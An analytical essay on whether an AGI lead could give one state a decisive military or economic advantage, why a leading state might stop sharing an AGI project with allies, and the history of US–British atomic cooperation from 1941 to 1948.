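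An attacker needs only one software flaw that the defender has missed, which favours the side with the better model. But defenders will have AI too, and can use it to find and repair flaws in their own source code before anyone attacks. A model that is a few months behind may be good enough to find most of the same flaws. The balance probably depends on how quickly defenders install repairs. Military and industrial equipment can run on old software for decades, so a four-month lead could matter a good deal if the opponent is slow to install repairs, but very little otherwise.

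A leading state could also use cyber operations to keep its lead, by stealing rivals' research or sabotaging their training runs. But rivals can do the same to the leader, and they would have more reason to as they fell further behind.

### Weapons that could defeat nuclear forces

The third route is through physical weapons. AGI might design better drones, sensors and missile defences much faster than human engineers can. This could change a conventional war, but a state that wanted to dominate Russia or China would still have to deal with their nuclear weapons, whether its lead came from better conventional weapons, hacking or economic growth.

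Nuclear deterrence rests on a secure second strike, which Nikita Lalwani described in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours as the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. This ability depends on enough warheads surviving to do the attacker unacceptable damage, and not much on how many a country has or how large they are. As long as both sides can count on being able to retaliate this way, a first strike would be suicidal.

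*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could remove the protection that nuclear deterrence provides, by making a counterforce strike possible. Such a strike aims to destroy almost all of an enemy's missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines before the enemy can use them. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, also by Pimpale, explains that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could do this to every other nuclear power at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

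To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to destroy almost every launcher. If the rival has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, 10 survive on average. At 99 percent, 2 survive on average, and the chance that none does is only about 13 percent. Even at 99.9 percent, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one survives. Missile defences might stop a few surviving missiles, but if they failed, the attacker could lose cities.

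The calculation treats each launcher as independent, but real launchers are not. An attacker might be able to disable them all at once through a single flaw in the rival's command system. But one submarine that escapes detection carries many missiles, and if the attacker is wrong about how submarines hide, the whole fleet could survive. The attacker would have trouble knowing which of these errors it had made until after it struck.

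This is also why a ratio on a capability benchmark is a poor guide to military power. A leader could be eight times better than its rival at nearly everything and still be unable to find the last submarine, or it might have a much smaller lead and find a way to track all submarines from space.

The leader would also have to build whatever its AI designed. Sensors need testing at sea, and interceptors need factories. Meanwhile, other nuclear powers could respond by making more warheads, moving them more often or preparing to launch at the first warning of an attack. Preparing to launch on warning would make accidental war more likely, but it would also make those powers harder to disarm.

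Specialists disagree about how likely AGI is to give one state a decisive advantage. Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, treat the effect of AGI on nuclear deterrence as the central issue in the race between the United States and China. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, contains differing views on whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive abilities. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is more sceptical. It grants that AGI could make better decisions than people and would certainly make faster ones, but expects both to be less revolutionary than they sound, given existing political and military realities. For example, an excellent plan for finding submarines is of little use to a navy that lacks the sensors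 to carry it out.

The sceptics' case seems stronger for now, because no one has publicly shown how AI would disarm a large nuclear power, and the attacker would have to succeed almost perfectly on the first attempt. Their case is weaker if AI research accelerates sharply, because a leader might then gain the equivalent of decades of military research before its rivals noticed. Survivable nuclear forces also protect only the states that have them or can rely on another state's.

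### Outgrowing everyone else

A state might gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone if its economy became so large that the others no longer mattered. Ordinary growth doesn't have this effect, because if American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times as large.

Forethought argues that AGI could change this. Once machines can do both mental and physical work, a country can invest its output in more machine workers, which produce more output, which pays for more workers. The growth rate then rises as the economy gets larger. In the simplest version, output at time *t* is

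*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. Take two economies that don't trade, one twice the size of the other. The formula has the larger one reaching infinite output at some date, which no real economy could do. But halfway to that date it is three times as large as the other, after 90 percent of the time it is 11 times as large, and after 99 percent it is about 100 times as large. A modest advantage at the start turns into an overwhelming one.

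Economic growth would have to become extraordinarily fast to give one state a decisive advantage. Forethought thinks output would need to double every couple of years, and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine arguments against very fast growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concluded that high confidence in such growth was unwarranted. Physical bottlenecks and regulation were among the main unknowns. In a RAND simulation covering 2025 to 2045, the economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster if it embraced AI agents. Even if a single country gained that much, its economy would only about double relative to the others in 20 years.

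Trade makes a decisive advantage even harder to gain. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if other countries got the same technology and traded with each other, they would outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to pull away alone. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, and suggests that a rise like Britain's in the industrial revolution would take it to about 70 percent. The United States would also have to absorb the losses from cutting back trade, including trade in goods it can't yet make for itself, such as the machines that make advanced chips. A government that expected to dominate afterwards might accept a few years of lower output.

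The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that followers can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to discover new technologies, while everyone else can buy its products and take them apart. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. An American AI might show German workers how to build advanced robots in a German factory, which would leave the robots in Germany. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort by the American government against the wishes of its own companies. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that spying and copying happen at human speed, so even a small country with a long enough head start could outpace them if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

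Forethought concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it worked hard to stop its technology from spreading. It considers a bloc of the United States and its allies most likely to do this, since they already produce more than half of world output and restrict exports of AI chips. But the members of such a bloc would have reason to worry about one another. If 51 of 100 equal countries can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25.

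Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, models the contest between a leader and a follower in more detail. The gaps between them in technology and in how widely they use AI each tend to close as the follower catches up, at rates *a* and *b*. But wider use generates experience that improves the leader's technology, with strength *β*, and better technology encourages wider use, with strength *ρ*. When hardware is plentiful and both gaps would close if left alone, they shrink only if

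*ab* > *βρ*.

If a technological lead helps the leading state extend it, as it would if AI research accelerated rapidly, then *a* is negative and the condition fails, no matter how weak the other effects are.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values for these and other quantities. Between 20 and 24 percent ended in convergence. Between 39 and 62 percent produced a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly investment responded. In the rest, the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

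These shares depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. Nobody has data on *β* or *ρ* for AGI, so he drew both from the whole range between 0 and 1. When both are at the midpoint, their product is 0.25, while the largest value of *ab* that his ranges allow is about 0.11. The technology gap is also self-reinforcing in five-eighths of the range for *a*. The model was therefore likely to produce divergence most of the time. Sytsma acknowledges this uncertainty and presents the results as possible outcomes rather than a forecast. He also does not claim that a state a hundred times richer could coerce the poorer one.

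The simulations are more informative about how the routes depend on each other. In 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, the technology gap was self-reinforcing. Without that, such gaps were rare and took longer to appear. The economic route thus depends heavily on AI research taking off, so the evidence that it has not yet taken off counts against both routes.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A medium-strength effort to restrict the leader's chips and slow its expansion prevented the hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6 percent of runs with it. Acting earlier worked better in both cases, but a government would have to do so before it could know whether the danger was real.

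### Acting on a modest chance

Nobody has shown that AGI would give a state a decisive advantage over nuclear-armed rivals, but a government might change its behaviour on much weaker evidence. Suppose it regards being dominated by a rival as 50 times as bad as the cost of a crash programme to build AGI first. The programme is then worth the cost if it lowers the chance of domination by more than 2 percentage points.

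A government that reasoned this way would also have to weigh the dangers the programme itself creates. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race that threatens American security. Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* as a series of strategic interactions, starting with a simple game played only once. In that game, both countries' economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage.

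Some evidence suggests that belief in a first-mover advantage affects what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would confer a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Real officials might be more careful, because participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their advice.

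American leaders may never believe that AGI could give one state a decisive advantage. Forethought thinks they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet than to expect a sudden leap beyond human ability. But it warns against assuming that states will keep behaving as they do today if they think such a leap is close, because they would fear losing all power to whoever got there first. A lead state that saw even a few percent chance of that outcome would have reason to hurry, guard its model more closely, and reconsider its promises to its partners.

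## Why a state with a decisive lead might stop sharing

Realists, who form one of the main schools of thought in international relations, would not be surprised if a state in the lead broke its promises to its partners. They start from what they call anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements between them. Each state therefore has to judge every deal partly by what the deal would let the others do to it later.

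### Relative gains

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, the political scientist Joseph Grieco (1988) argues that a state's security depends on how strong it is compared with others, so its first concern is to stop them from gaining on it. He was replying to scholars such as Robert Keohane, who assumed that a state mainly wants to do well for itself. They accepted that anarchy makes cooperation harder but thought international institutions could help states achieve it. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco predicts that if a state believes its partners are gaining more than it is from a joint project, it will stay out, pull out or commit much less, even if taking full part would bring it large gains of its own.

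A simple way to write this idea is to say that a state values a deal at

own gain − *k* × (partner's gain − own gain),

where *k* measures how much the state minds the partner catching up. Suppose a deal brings the lead state 2 and its partner 3. If *k* is zero, the deal is worth 2 to the lead state. If *k* is 2, the deal is worth nothing, and at any higher value the lead state would rather have no deal.

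An AGI project would probably divide its gains in this lopsided way. The United States would have a frontier model even without its allies, so their money and chips would improve its position only somewhat, while the allies would gain a model they otherwise lacked. The space station's gains were similarly lopsided, since Canada and Japan could not have built one alone, but the United States does not seem to have minded. So the disagreement is about what makes *k* large.

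Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that relative gains matter when force is a usable option, because a state that gains more now could use its advantage to attack later. This explanation doesn't assume that states value being ahead for its own sake. When war would be too damaging to consider, a state can take the larger gain for itself and ignore what its partner gets. No state could use an hour of ISS crew time to coerce Japan, but whether one could use an AGI to do so depends on how much of the military power discussed in the previous section AGI would provide, and on whether it would make pressure short of war much easier.

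Duncan Snidal, also writing in 1991, found that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two. Suppose two of ten competing states make the deal above. The one that gains 2 falls behind its partner by 1 but moves ahead of each of the other eight by 2. If it turned down every such deal, it would fall behind the states that accepted them. By this reasoning, the United States should accept a deal that helps Japan more than itself if the deal also puts the United States further ahead of China.

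I find Snidal's point persuasive for most technologies, but a decisive strategic advantage would weaken it. A state that could dominate everyone at once would not need small gains against third parties. The contest would then look more like one between two players, the leader and everybody else, and Snidal agrees that relative gains do the most harm to cooperation when there are only two players. He also accepted that relative gains might still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states are much more important than the rest.

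In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out reasons besides the threat of force for states to care about relative gains. If Grieco is right, Washington could still care about what its allies gained even if there were no threat of force between them.

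### Promises and shifts in power

Relative gains mostly affect whether a leading state signs a deal and how much it offers. The theory of commitment problems, which covers promises broken later, comes mainly from research on why wars happen.

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason states sometimes fail to reach a settlement, according to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that they can't trust each other to keep it. He compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither has good reason to believe the other's promise to leave him alone.

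People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate without an outside enforcer, because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation later. Fearon points out that this doesn't work for gunslingers, however long they expect to live, because a dead man can't retaliate. He cites Powell's 1991 paper for one of the models that demonstrate this. The partners in an AGI project would presumably survive a betrayal, but they couldn't punish the lead state either if the betrayal left it with a decisive advantage.

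Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several kinds of breakdown have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. Powell (2004) had already found this cause in models of coups and long civil wars. A state that is weak now but will soon be strong has to offer a stronger neighbour at least as much as the neighbour could expect from a war. The weak state may not be able to provide all of this at once, so it promises to give the rest in later years. But by then it will be strong enough to refuse, and the neighbour attacks now because it expects that refusal.

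In the simplest version, the rising state's chance of winning a war goes up once, by *s*, and a war destroys a share *w* of whatever the two are fighting over. If both care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to attack early when

*s*(1 − *w*) > *w*.

If war destroys 20 percent, this happens when *s* is more than 25 percentage points. A jump from 30 to 60 percent would lead to war. The same rise spread over six years, at 5 points a year, would not meet the condition in any year, because each year's change would be small compared with what both sides save by staying at peace.

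In an AGI project, the lead state would be the one about to grow stronger. Its partners would have the most leverage at the start, when it still needed their chips, machines and money, and it would be asking them to give up that leverage in return for later benefits. A disappointed ally would be very unlikely to attack the United States, but it could withhold its contribution. A rival might attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the LessWrong forum, applies Fearon's reasoning to states competing over advanced AI and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

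Partners might hope to protect themselves by handing over a little at a time. A later model of Fearon's, which Powell's 2006 paper describes, gives some support for this. Two states bargain over land that is itself a source of military strength, as the Golan Heights were in 1967, so each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. The state that is losing ground never fights, as long as a small piece of land brings only a small change in strength, because each demand leaves it just as well off giving way as fighting.

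This is peaceful, but still bad for the state that keeps giving way. The result also depends on the military balance shifting without jumps. If one piece of land contains a mountain pass that changes the balance, the two may fight over it. In Powell's version, the jump has to be fairly large to cause a war, at least *w*/(1 − *w*), which is again 25 points when war destroys 20 percent.

Belfield proposes an institution that grows one generation of chips at a time, and he expects such institutions to create their own pressure against loopholes and free-riding. That seems plausible while each generation of AI is a modest improvement on the last. But if AI research began to accelerate by itself, one generation could give a state a decisive lead, and the partners might not recognise which generation it was until they had helped to build it.

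The direction in which power is expected to shift also matters. Under the interim agreements that set up the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964, the United States had 60.1 percent of the votes, and its company COMSAT ran the system. In return, the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, it accepted a 40 percent cap on its votes and handed over management of the system after a transition.

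In this case, the United States led and gave up control as it had promised. But everyone involved had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was giving up influence it expected to lose anyway. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make such a bargain over AGI if its dominance is going to grow.

### An illustrative model

The theory says that a leader will break its word if the prize is large enough, but it doesn't say how likely the prize has to be. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary. It has five quantities:

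- *B* = 2 is what cooperation is worth to the lead state each year, after subtracting what sharing costs it.
- *d* = 0.9 is the discount factor, which means that the lead state values a benefit next year at nine-tenths of the same benefit now.
- *G* = 5 is what the lead state gains at once by withholding, for instance by keeping a year's revenue and computing power for itself.
- *D* = 200 is how much more a decisive advantage would be worth to the lead state than having AGI jointly with its partners.
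- *p* is the probability that withholding brings this advantage.

If the lead state withholds, its partners stop cooperating for good. It therefore loses a benefit worth 1.8 next year, 1.62 the year after, and so on. The whole series adds up to

*dB*/(1 − *d*) = (0.9 × 2)/0.1 = 18.

So the lead state keeps sharing as long as

18 ≥ 5 + 200*p*.

For a space station, *p* is zero. The lead state gains 5 and loses 18 by withholding, so it has no reason to do it. For AGI, the deal fails once *p* exceeds 13/200, or 6.5 percent. If the advantage is worth ten times as much (*D* = 2,000), that threshold falls to 0.65 percent.

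| Case | *p* | *D* | Gain from withholding | Is the deal worth keeping, at 18? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | 0 | 200 | 5 | Yes |
| AGI | 5% | 200 | 15 | Yes |
| AGI | 10% | 200 | 25 | No |
| AGI with higher stakes | 0.5% | 2,000 | 15 | Yes |
| AGI with higher stakes | 1% | 2,000 | 25 | No |

The 6.5 percent is only illustrative, because nobody knows what *D* is. But *p* and *D* matter only through their product, so a small chance can end a sharing deal just as it can justify a crash programme. If the stakes are high enough, sceptics of AGI's power would have to persuade the lead state that the chance was well under one percent.

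The result also depends on how patient the lead state is. With a discount factor of 0.95, future cooperation is worth 38 and the deal holds until *p* reaches 16.5 percent. With a discount factor of 0.8, future cooperation is worth 8 and the deal fails when *p* is above 1.5 percent. A government that expects to lose the next election, or that thinks AGI will soon make existing agreements irrelevant, might behave as if its discount factor were low.

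Partners could try to keep the lead state in the deal by contributing more. If *p* is 10 percent and *D* is 200, they would have to raise the yearly benefit from 2 to about 2.8, which they might manage. If *D* is 2,000, they would have to raise it to about 22.8, more than eleven times its original level. The required contribution grows with *D* but the partners' budgets do not, so they may be able to outweigh only a modest temptation to leave.

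The inequality does not include what the partners have already paid, because the lead state keeps that money, or the data centres it bought, whether or not it goes on sharing. Its choice depends only on what it can still get from the partners and what it can gain without them. Britain's help with the bomb did not stop Congress from cutting off atomic cooperation after the Second World War. Past contributions may even weaken the partners' position, since a project that has used them well is closer to AGI, which raises *p*.

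A contribution can still protect a partner if the partner can take it back or switch it off, or if the lead state will need more of it. Money already spent and research already published meet none of these conditions.

### What partners would do if they saw it coming

Partners can foresee that the lead state might stop sharing once the model is powerful enough. If they expect this, they have reason to contribute less from the start, especially of anything they could never recover.

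This caution can make the breakdown they fear happen sooner. Suppose they plan to leave in three years, before the dangerous stage. Three more years of cooperation would then be worth about 4.9 to the lead state, slightly less than the 5 it could gain by withholding now. It would have reason to stop sharing even while *p* was zero.

The lead state could promise to be generous later, but Powell's 2006 paper shows how little such a promise may be worth. Suppose the project produces 1 unit of value a year for ever, worth 10 in total at the same discount factor. If the lead state could secure 9 of the 10 by acting alone once it had AGI, nobody should believe a promise that left it with less than 9. The most it could credibly offer its partners from next year on would be a total of 1, which is worth 0.9 today. Even if it also gave them everything the project produced this year, they would get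 only 1.9. Partners who could get 3 by staying out would refuse, even though some division of the 10 might leave everyone better off.

If the lead state could secure only 5 by itself, it could credibly offer up to 5.5, leaving plenty of room for a deal. So a partner should first ask what the lead state could get alone after AGI arrives, and then what percentage of the benefits the treaty promises.

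The partners also could not find out what the lead state expected by asking it. Fearon shows that when a state gives up nothing by making a statement and would be treated better for making it, other states learn nothing from it. Every lead state would call a decisive advantage unlikely, whether it put the chance at 1 percent or 30. The partners would learn more from actions that a state planning to defect would not want to take, such as building half of the data centres abroad or letting foreign engineers work on the main training run.

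Partners' other option is to demand control before they contribute. The split weights and kill switches in Forethought's later plan would reduce *p*, because a lead state that can't run the AI alone is less likely to gain a decisive advantage by leaving.

Giving partners control would also constrain Washington while the project was going well. It would have to negotiate over deployments it could otherwise order, and accept that an ally could switch off its computers during a crisis. Partners want the most control when the stakes are highest, which is also when Washington would be most reluctant to grant it.

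### Where the model is too simple

The model treats the lead state as a single person with one set of interests, but the people who decide whether to share may gain or lose much more than the country does. Powell sketches a model in which a ruling faction starts a war that is bad for its country, because winning makes the faction more likely to stay in power. The faction prefers a large share of a smaller total. Something similar could happen with AGI. If the governing faction got a tenth of the benefits of cooperation, worth 1.8 to it, but half of the immediate gain from withholding, worth 2.5, it would withhold even with no prospect of a decisive advantage.

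Other groups might want to keep sharing. AI companies earn money from foreign customers, and diplomats and military officers depend on allies for bases and intelligence. These groups could make it slow and unpleasant for a president to end the arrangement. They might not resist for long if the president could present withholding as a matter of national survival, but the president still could not end it immediately and alone.

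Reputation is a more serious omission. The United States deals with its allies on trade, bases, intelligence and much else, and a betrayal over AGI would damage all of these relationships. Suppose the damage is worth 30, but only if the gamble fails, since a state that could dominate everyone would have little use for a good name. The lead state then keeps sharing as long as

18 + 30(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + 200*p*,

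which is true until *p* reaches about 19 percent, nearly three times the original threshold. With *D* at 2,000 the threshold rises from 0.65 to about 2 percent. It is sometimes said that reputation means nothing to a state with overwhelming power. That may be true afterwards, but when the lead state makes its choice it doesn't know whether the gamble will succeed, and at these values of *p* it will most likely still need its friends the following year.

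States do make large sacrifices for their reputations. Fearon notes that some accounts explain the American wars in Korea and Vietnam this way. But the lead state can withhold access without openly breaking its word. It could delay access to a new model on safety grounds, or conclude that its export laws forbid the transfer, a reason for refusal that the space station treaty also allows. If its allies can't tell a genuine safety delay from a broken promise, its reputation may suffer very little.

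Law would restrain the lead state more through its own institutions than through any international court. If Congress had written the sharing terms into domestic law, officials who ignored them would risk lawsuits and hearings, although Congress could later repeal the law. Leaders can also make public commitments, so that breaking them could hurt them politically at home. Fearon lists this among the ways a state can make its statements more believable. But it works only if voters would punish the broken promise, and they might well reward a president who kept AGI in American hands.

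The most important simplification is probably the use of a single value for *D*, the lead state's loss when a partner also has AGI. That loss depends heavily on who the partner is. If China had the same model as the United States, most of the American advantage would disappear. If Canada had it, the United States would lose its edge over Canada but keep nearly all of its edge over China. If *D* is only 10 for a close ally, withholding brings at most 15 even if it is certain to succeed, so the lead state should always share. The same is true at any probability as long as *D* is below 13.

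This fits the advice in Forethought's Intelsat study, which predicts that a project limited to the Five Eyes would have fewer problems with trust and information sharing. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence services have worked together for decades. The study also suggests giving a few founders full access and everyone else more limited access, which amounts to sorting partners by *D*.

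A low *D* can rise. An ally can elect a hostile government or fail to protect the weights from thieves, and sharing with it would then do some of the same harm as sharing with China. A low *D* also does not help the allies outside the inner group, who are the most likely to be asked for money without getting the weights.

The lead state could also share only part of what the project produces. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack while they also have other disputes to settle. They can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but only up to a point. Past that point, one of them would do better by attacking. An AGI project could have a similar limit. The lead state might give its partners last year's model and keep the newest one. It would have less to gain by breaking this agreement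 than by breaking one to share everything, since it would already hold most of the advantage that withholding could bring. The agreement might therefore last for years, but the partners would still be exposed to the power that worried them.

This seems more likely than a sudden betrayal. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first, but Fearon doesn't find even them reasoning that one side would always attack whatever they agreed. They had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages usually make agreement harder by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep. He considers wars fought to forestall a future shift in power more common, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as one. Those wars were between rivals, so they are weak evidence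 of how often allies stop cooperating for the same reason.

### Enforcing a deal against the strongest member

Most of these restraints depend on the lead state still needing something from others, whether goodwill, trade or the next shipment of chips. A decisive advantage might remove that need. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, who wrote the Intelsat study for Forethought, included the problem in their March 2025 list of questions for future work. They asked what mechanisms could make members keep their commitments, and whether enforcing them is technically feasible even if one member gains a decisive strategic advantage. They did not answer either question.

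A state with a decisive lead would be hard to hold to a sharing agreement because the usual methods of enforcement would be weakest when its partners needed them most. Sanctions, expulsion and retaliation all require someone strong enough to impose them. An enforcement mechanism would still work after the lead state had pulled ahead only if it was already in place and that state couldn't remove it.

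Forethought's split weights and kill switches are an attempt at this. They might stop a lead state from seizing the joint model, but they would do less to stop it from training another model in a secret data centre, using what its engineers had learned. The partners would need to monitor all of the lead state's large computing facilities, including military ones, and to be sure that its AI could not help it evade the monitoring. A lead state might accept such inspections while it was unsure of winning the race, but it would have to accept them before it knew how much it would be giving up.

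## What happened when allies shared militarily important technology

If high military stakes make states less willing to share, the history of alliances should show it. Since the 1940s the United States has shared with its allies at least four technologies far more useful in war than a space laboratory: the atomic bomb, codebreaking, communications satellites and the F-35 fighter. The atomic bomb matters most to the AGI debate because for four years after 1945 the United States was the only country that could build one.

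### How Britain joined the Manhattan Project

Britain was ahead at first in atomic bomb research. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, when others had assumed it would take tons. In July 1941 a British government committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years. British scientists took these findings to Washington, where they helped persuade President Roosevelt to expand the American effort that October.

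Two days after that decision, Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill that their countries might run the work jointly. Churchill took until December to reply, and his officials held back, partly because they doubted American security, although Soviet spies had already penetrated the British project. By mid-1942 Britain was spending about £430,000 a year on research, while the Americans were spending £8.75 million and had awarded construction contracts worth £100 million. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that it would soon have little to bring to a merger.

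American officials had reached a similar view. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the United States was doing nine-tenths of the work and should share no more than it had to. In December 1942 Roosevelt agreed to limit Britain to information it could use during the war. Britain retaliated by withholding its own information and scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. British officials estimated that a separate project would take up to five years, some 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and they decided to approach Washington again.

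Roosevelt chose to resume the exchange in July 1943. By then some of his science advisers thought a few British physicists, especially James Chadwick, would be useful enough to justify showing them how the weapon worked. Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. Its main terms were:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.
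- Neither would give information to a third party without the other's consent.
- Since the United States carried most of the cost of production, its president would decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war.
- Scientists working on the same problem would exchange information freely. For the design and running of large plants, they would exchange only what helped to finish the bomb sooner.
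- A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work and allocate scarce materials.

Britain got a veto over the use of the bomb in return for a small part of the work. Chadwick led a team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, and four of its members became group leaders. Other British scientists worked on separating uranium in New York and California, and a Welsh factory supplied nickel powder for one of the processes. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, called the British contribution to that division essential. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered British help "helpful but not vital". He also thought, however, that without Britain's early and continuing interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

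The consent clause was applied once, in July 1945, when the senior British member of the committee agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. The committee recorded this as its own decision. The clause on third parties restrained Britain more. Britain had promised to share atomic information with France in return for the use of French patents, but it broke that promise after the Americans found out in 1944 and objected.

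### How the arrangement came apart

The Quebec Agreement dealt mainly with the war, so Churchill wanted something that would last longer. In September 1944 he and Roosevelt initialled a short memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In it they agreed that full collaboration on atomic energy, for military and commercial purposes, would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

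Roosevelt told almost nobody about the memorandum before he died the following April, and his officials couldn't find the American copy. Stimson had to ask the British for theirs. In July 1945, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* enclosed a photograph of it, which a trusted officer had brought by plane. Groves doubted that the memorandum was genuine. The American copy turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide. Someone who didn't know that "Tube Alloys" was the code name for the bomb had apparently taken it for a document about naval guns.

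In November 1945 Harry Truman, the new president, signed another statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers, this time promising "full and effective cooperation". They soon disagreed about what it meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, which Arneson wrote for colleagues at the State Department as its adviser on atomic energy, describes the dispute. Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. American negotiators were reluctant to help build them there because Britain would be so exposed in another war. They also thought a new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations, where it might upset the negotiations over international control that led to the American Baruch Plan.

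Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, told Truman that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was entitled to American help in resuming it. He complained that the Americans readily cooperated on uranium ore, which benefited them, but were much less willing to cooperate on work that would benefit Britain. Truman replied that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant helping Britain build a plutonium plant.

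Congress then made the argument largely irrelevant by passing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, which created a category of "restricted data" that even allies could not receive. Truman signed it on 1 August. The few British scientists still at Los Alamos lost access to papers they had written only days before, and the last British government employee left in April 1947.

Britain had contributed when the United States needed help, and the United States stopped sharing once it had the bomb. This was only partly a commitment problem. Truman's administration did read its promise as narrowly as it could, but most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, so they can hardly have set out to break it. Their bill was mainly about who should control atomic energy at home, and they debated it during a spy scandal, after a Soviet defector in Canada had exposed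 Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the joint project in Montreal.

Secrecy therefore made the promise weaker. An AGI partner that relied on private assurances from one president would run the same risk.

### Uranium for information

Britain still had some control over uranium ore. In 1944 the United States, Britain and Canada had set up a joint trust to buy uranium so that they would not bid against each other. Its main supplier was a mine in the Belgian Congo, and British investors held about 30 percent of the company that owned the mine. The Americans took all the ore during the war, but in July 1946 Britain and the United States agreed to split new supplies equally. According to Arneson, Britain then accumulated far more ore than it could use, while the American programme ran short.

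By late 1947 American officials wanted that ore badly, but they couldn't agree on what to offer for it. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) record that on 24 November Robert Lovett, the acting secretary of state, told the others that many in Congress wanted to make uranium a condition of Marshall Plan aid to Europe. He thought this would fail, because no British government would give up something so important to its security for a sum that barely eased its financial crisis.

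The Atomic Energy Commission, which now ran the American programme, was wary of offering the British information in exchange for ore because the McMahon Act limited what it could share. The committee's American secretary pointed out that the commission's draft gave the British no particular reason to keep talking, let alone give up their ore stockpile. The State Department agreed not to propose an explicit trade, but it wanted permission to discuss both information and ore.

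The two governments and Canada agreed on 7 January 1948 to a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement that, unlike a treaty, did not need the Senate's approval. Lovett explained it to the congressional committee on atomic energy two weeks later (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948).

The United States would get all the ore the Congo produced for two years, another 250 tons that had been on its way to Britain, and most of a British stockpile of about 3,200 tons. Britain also gave up its veto over the bomb, which had appalled senior members of Congress when they learned of it in 1947. In return, Britain kept enough ore for its current needs, the president no longer had power over its atomic industry, and it could exchange information with the Americans in nine agreed areas.

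The British negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship any of the ore stockpile. They changed their position after the Americans argued that no part of the Western world would be safe if American bomb production slowed. Britain's need for American protection therefore weakened the leverage it had from the ore.

Lovett described the terms on information as "heavily loaded in our favor". He was talking to legislators who disliked the wartime agreements, so he had reason to make the deal sound good for the United States. But Arneson, writing later for colleagues, reported that the United States had shared less than Britain wanted, mainly because of the McMahon Act.

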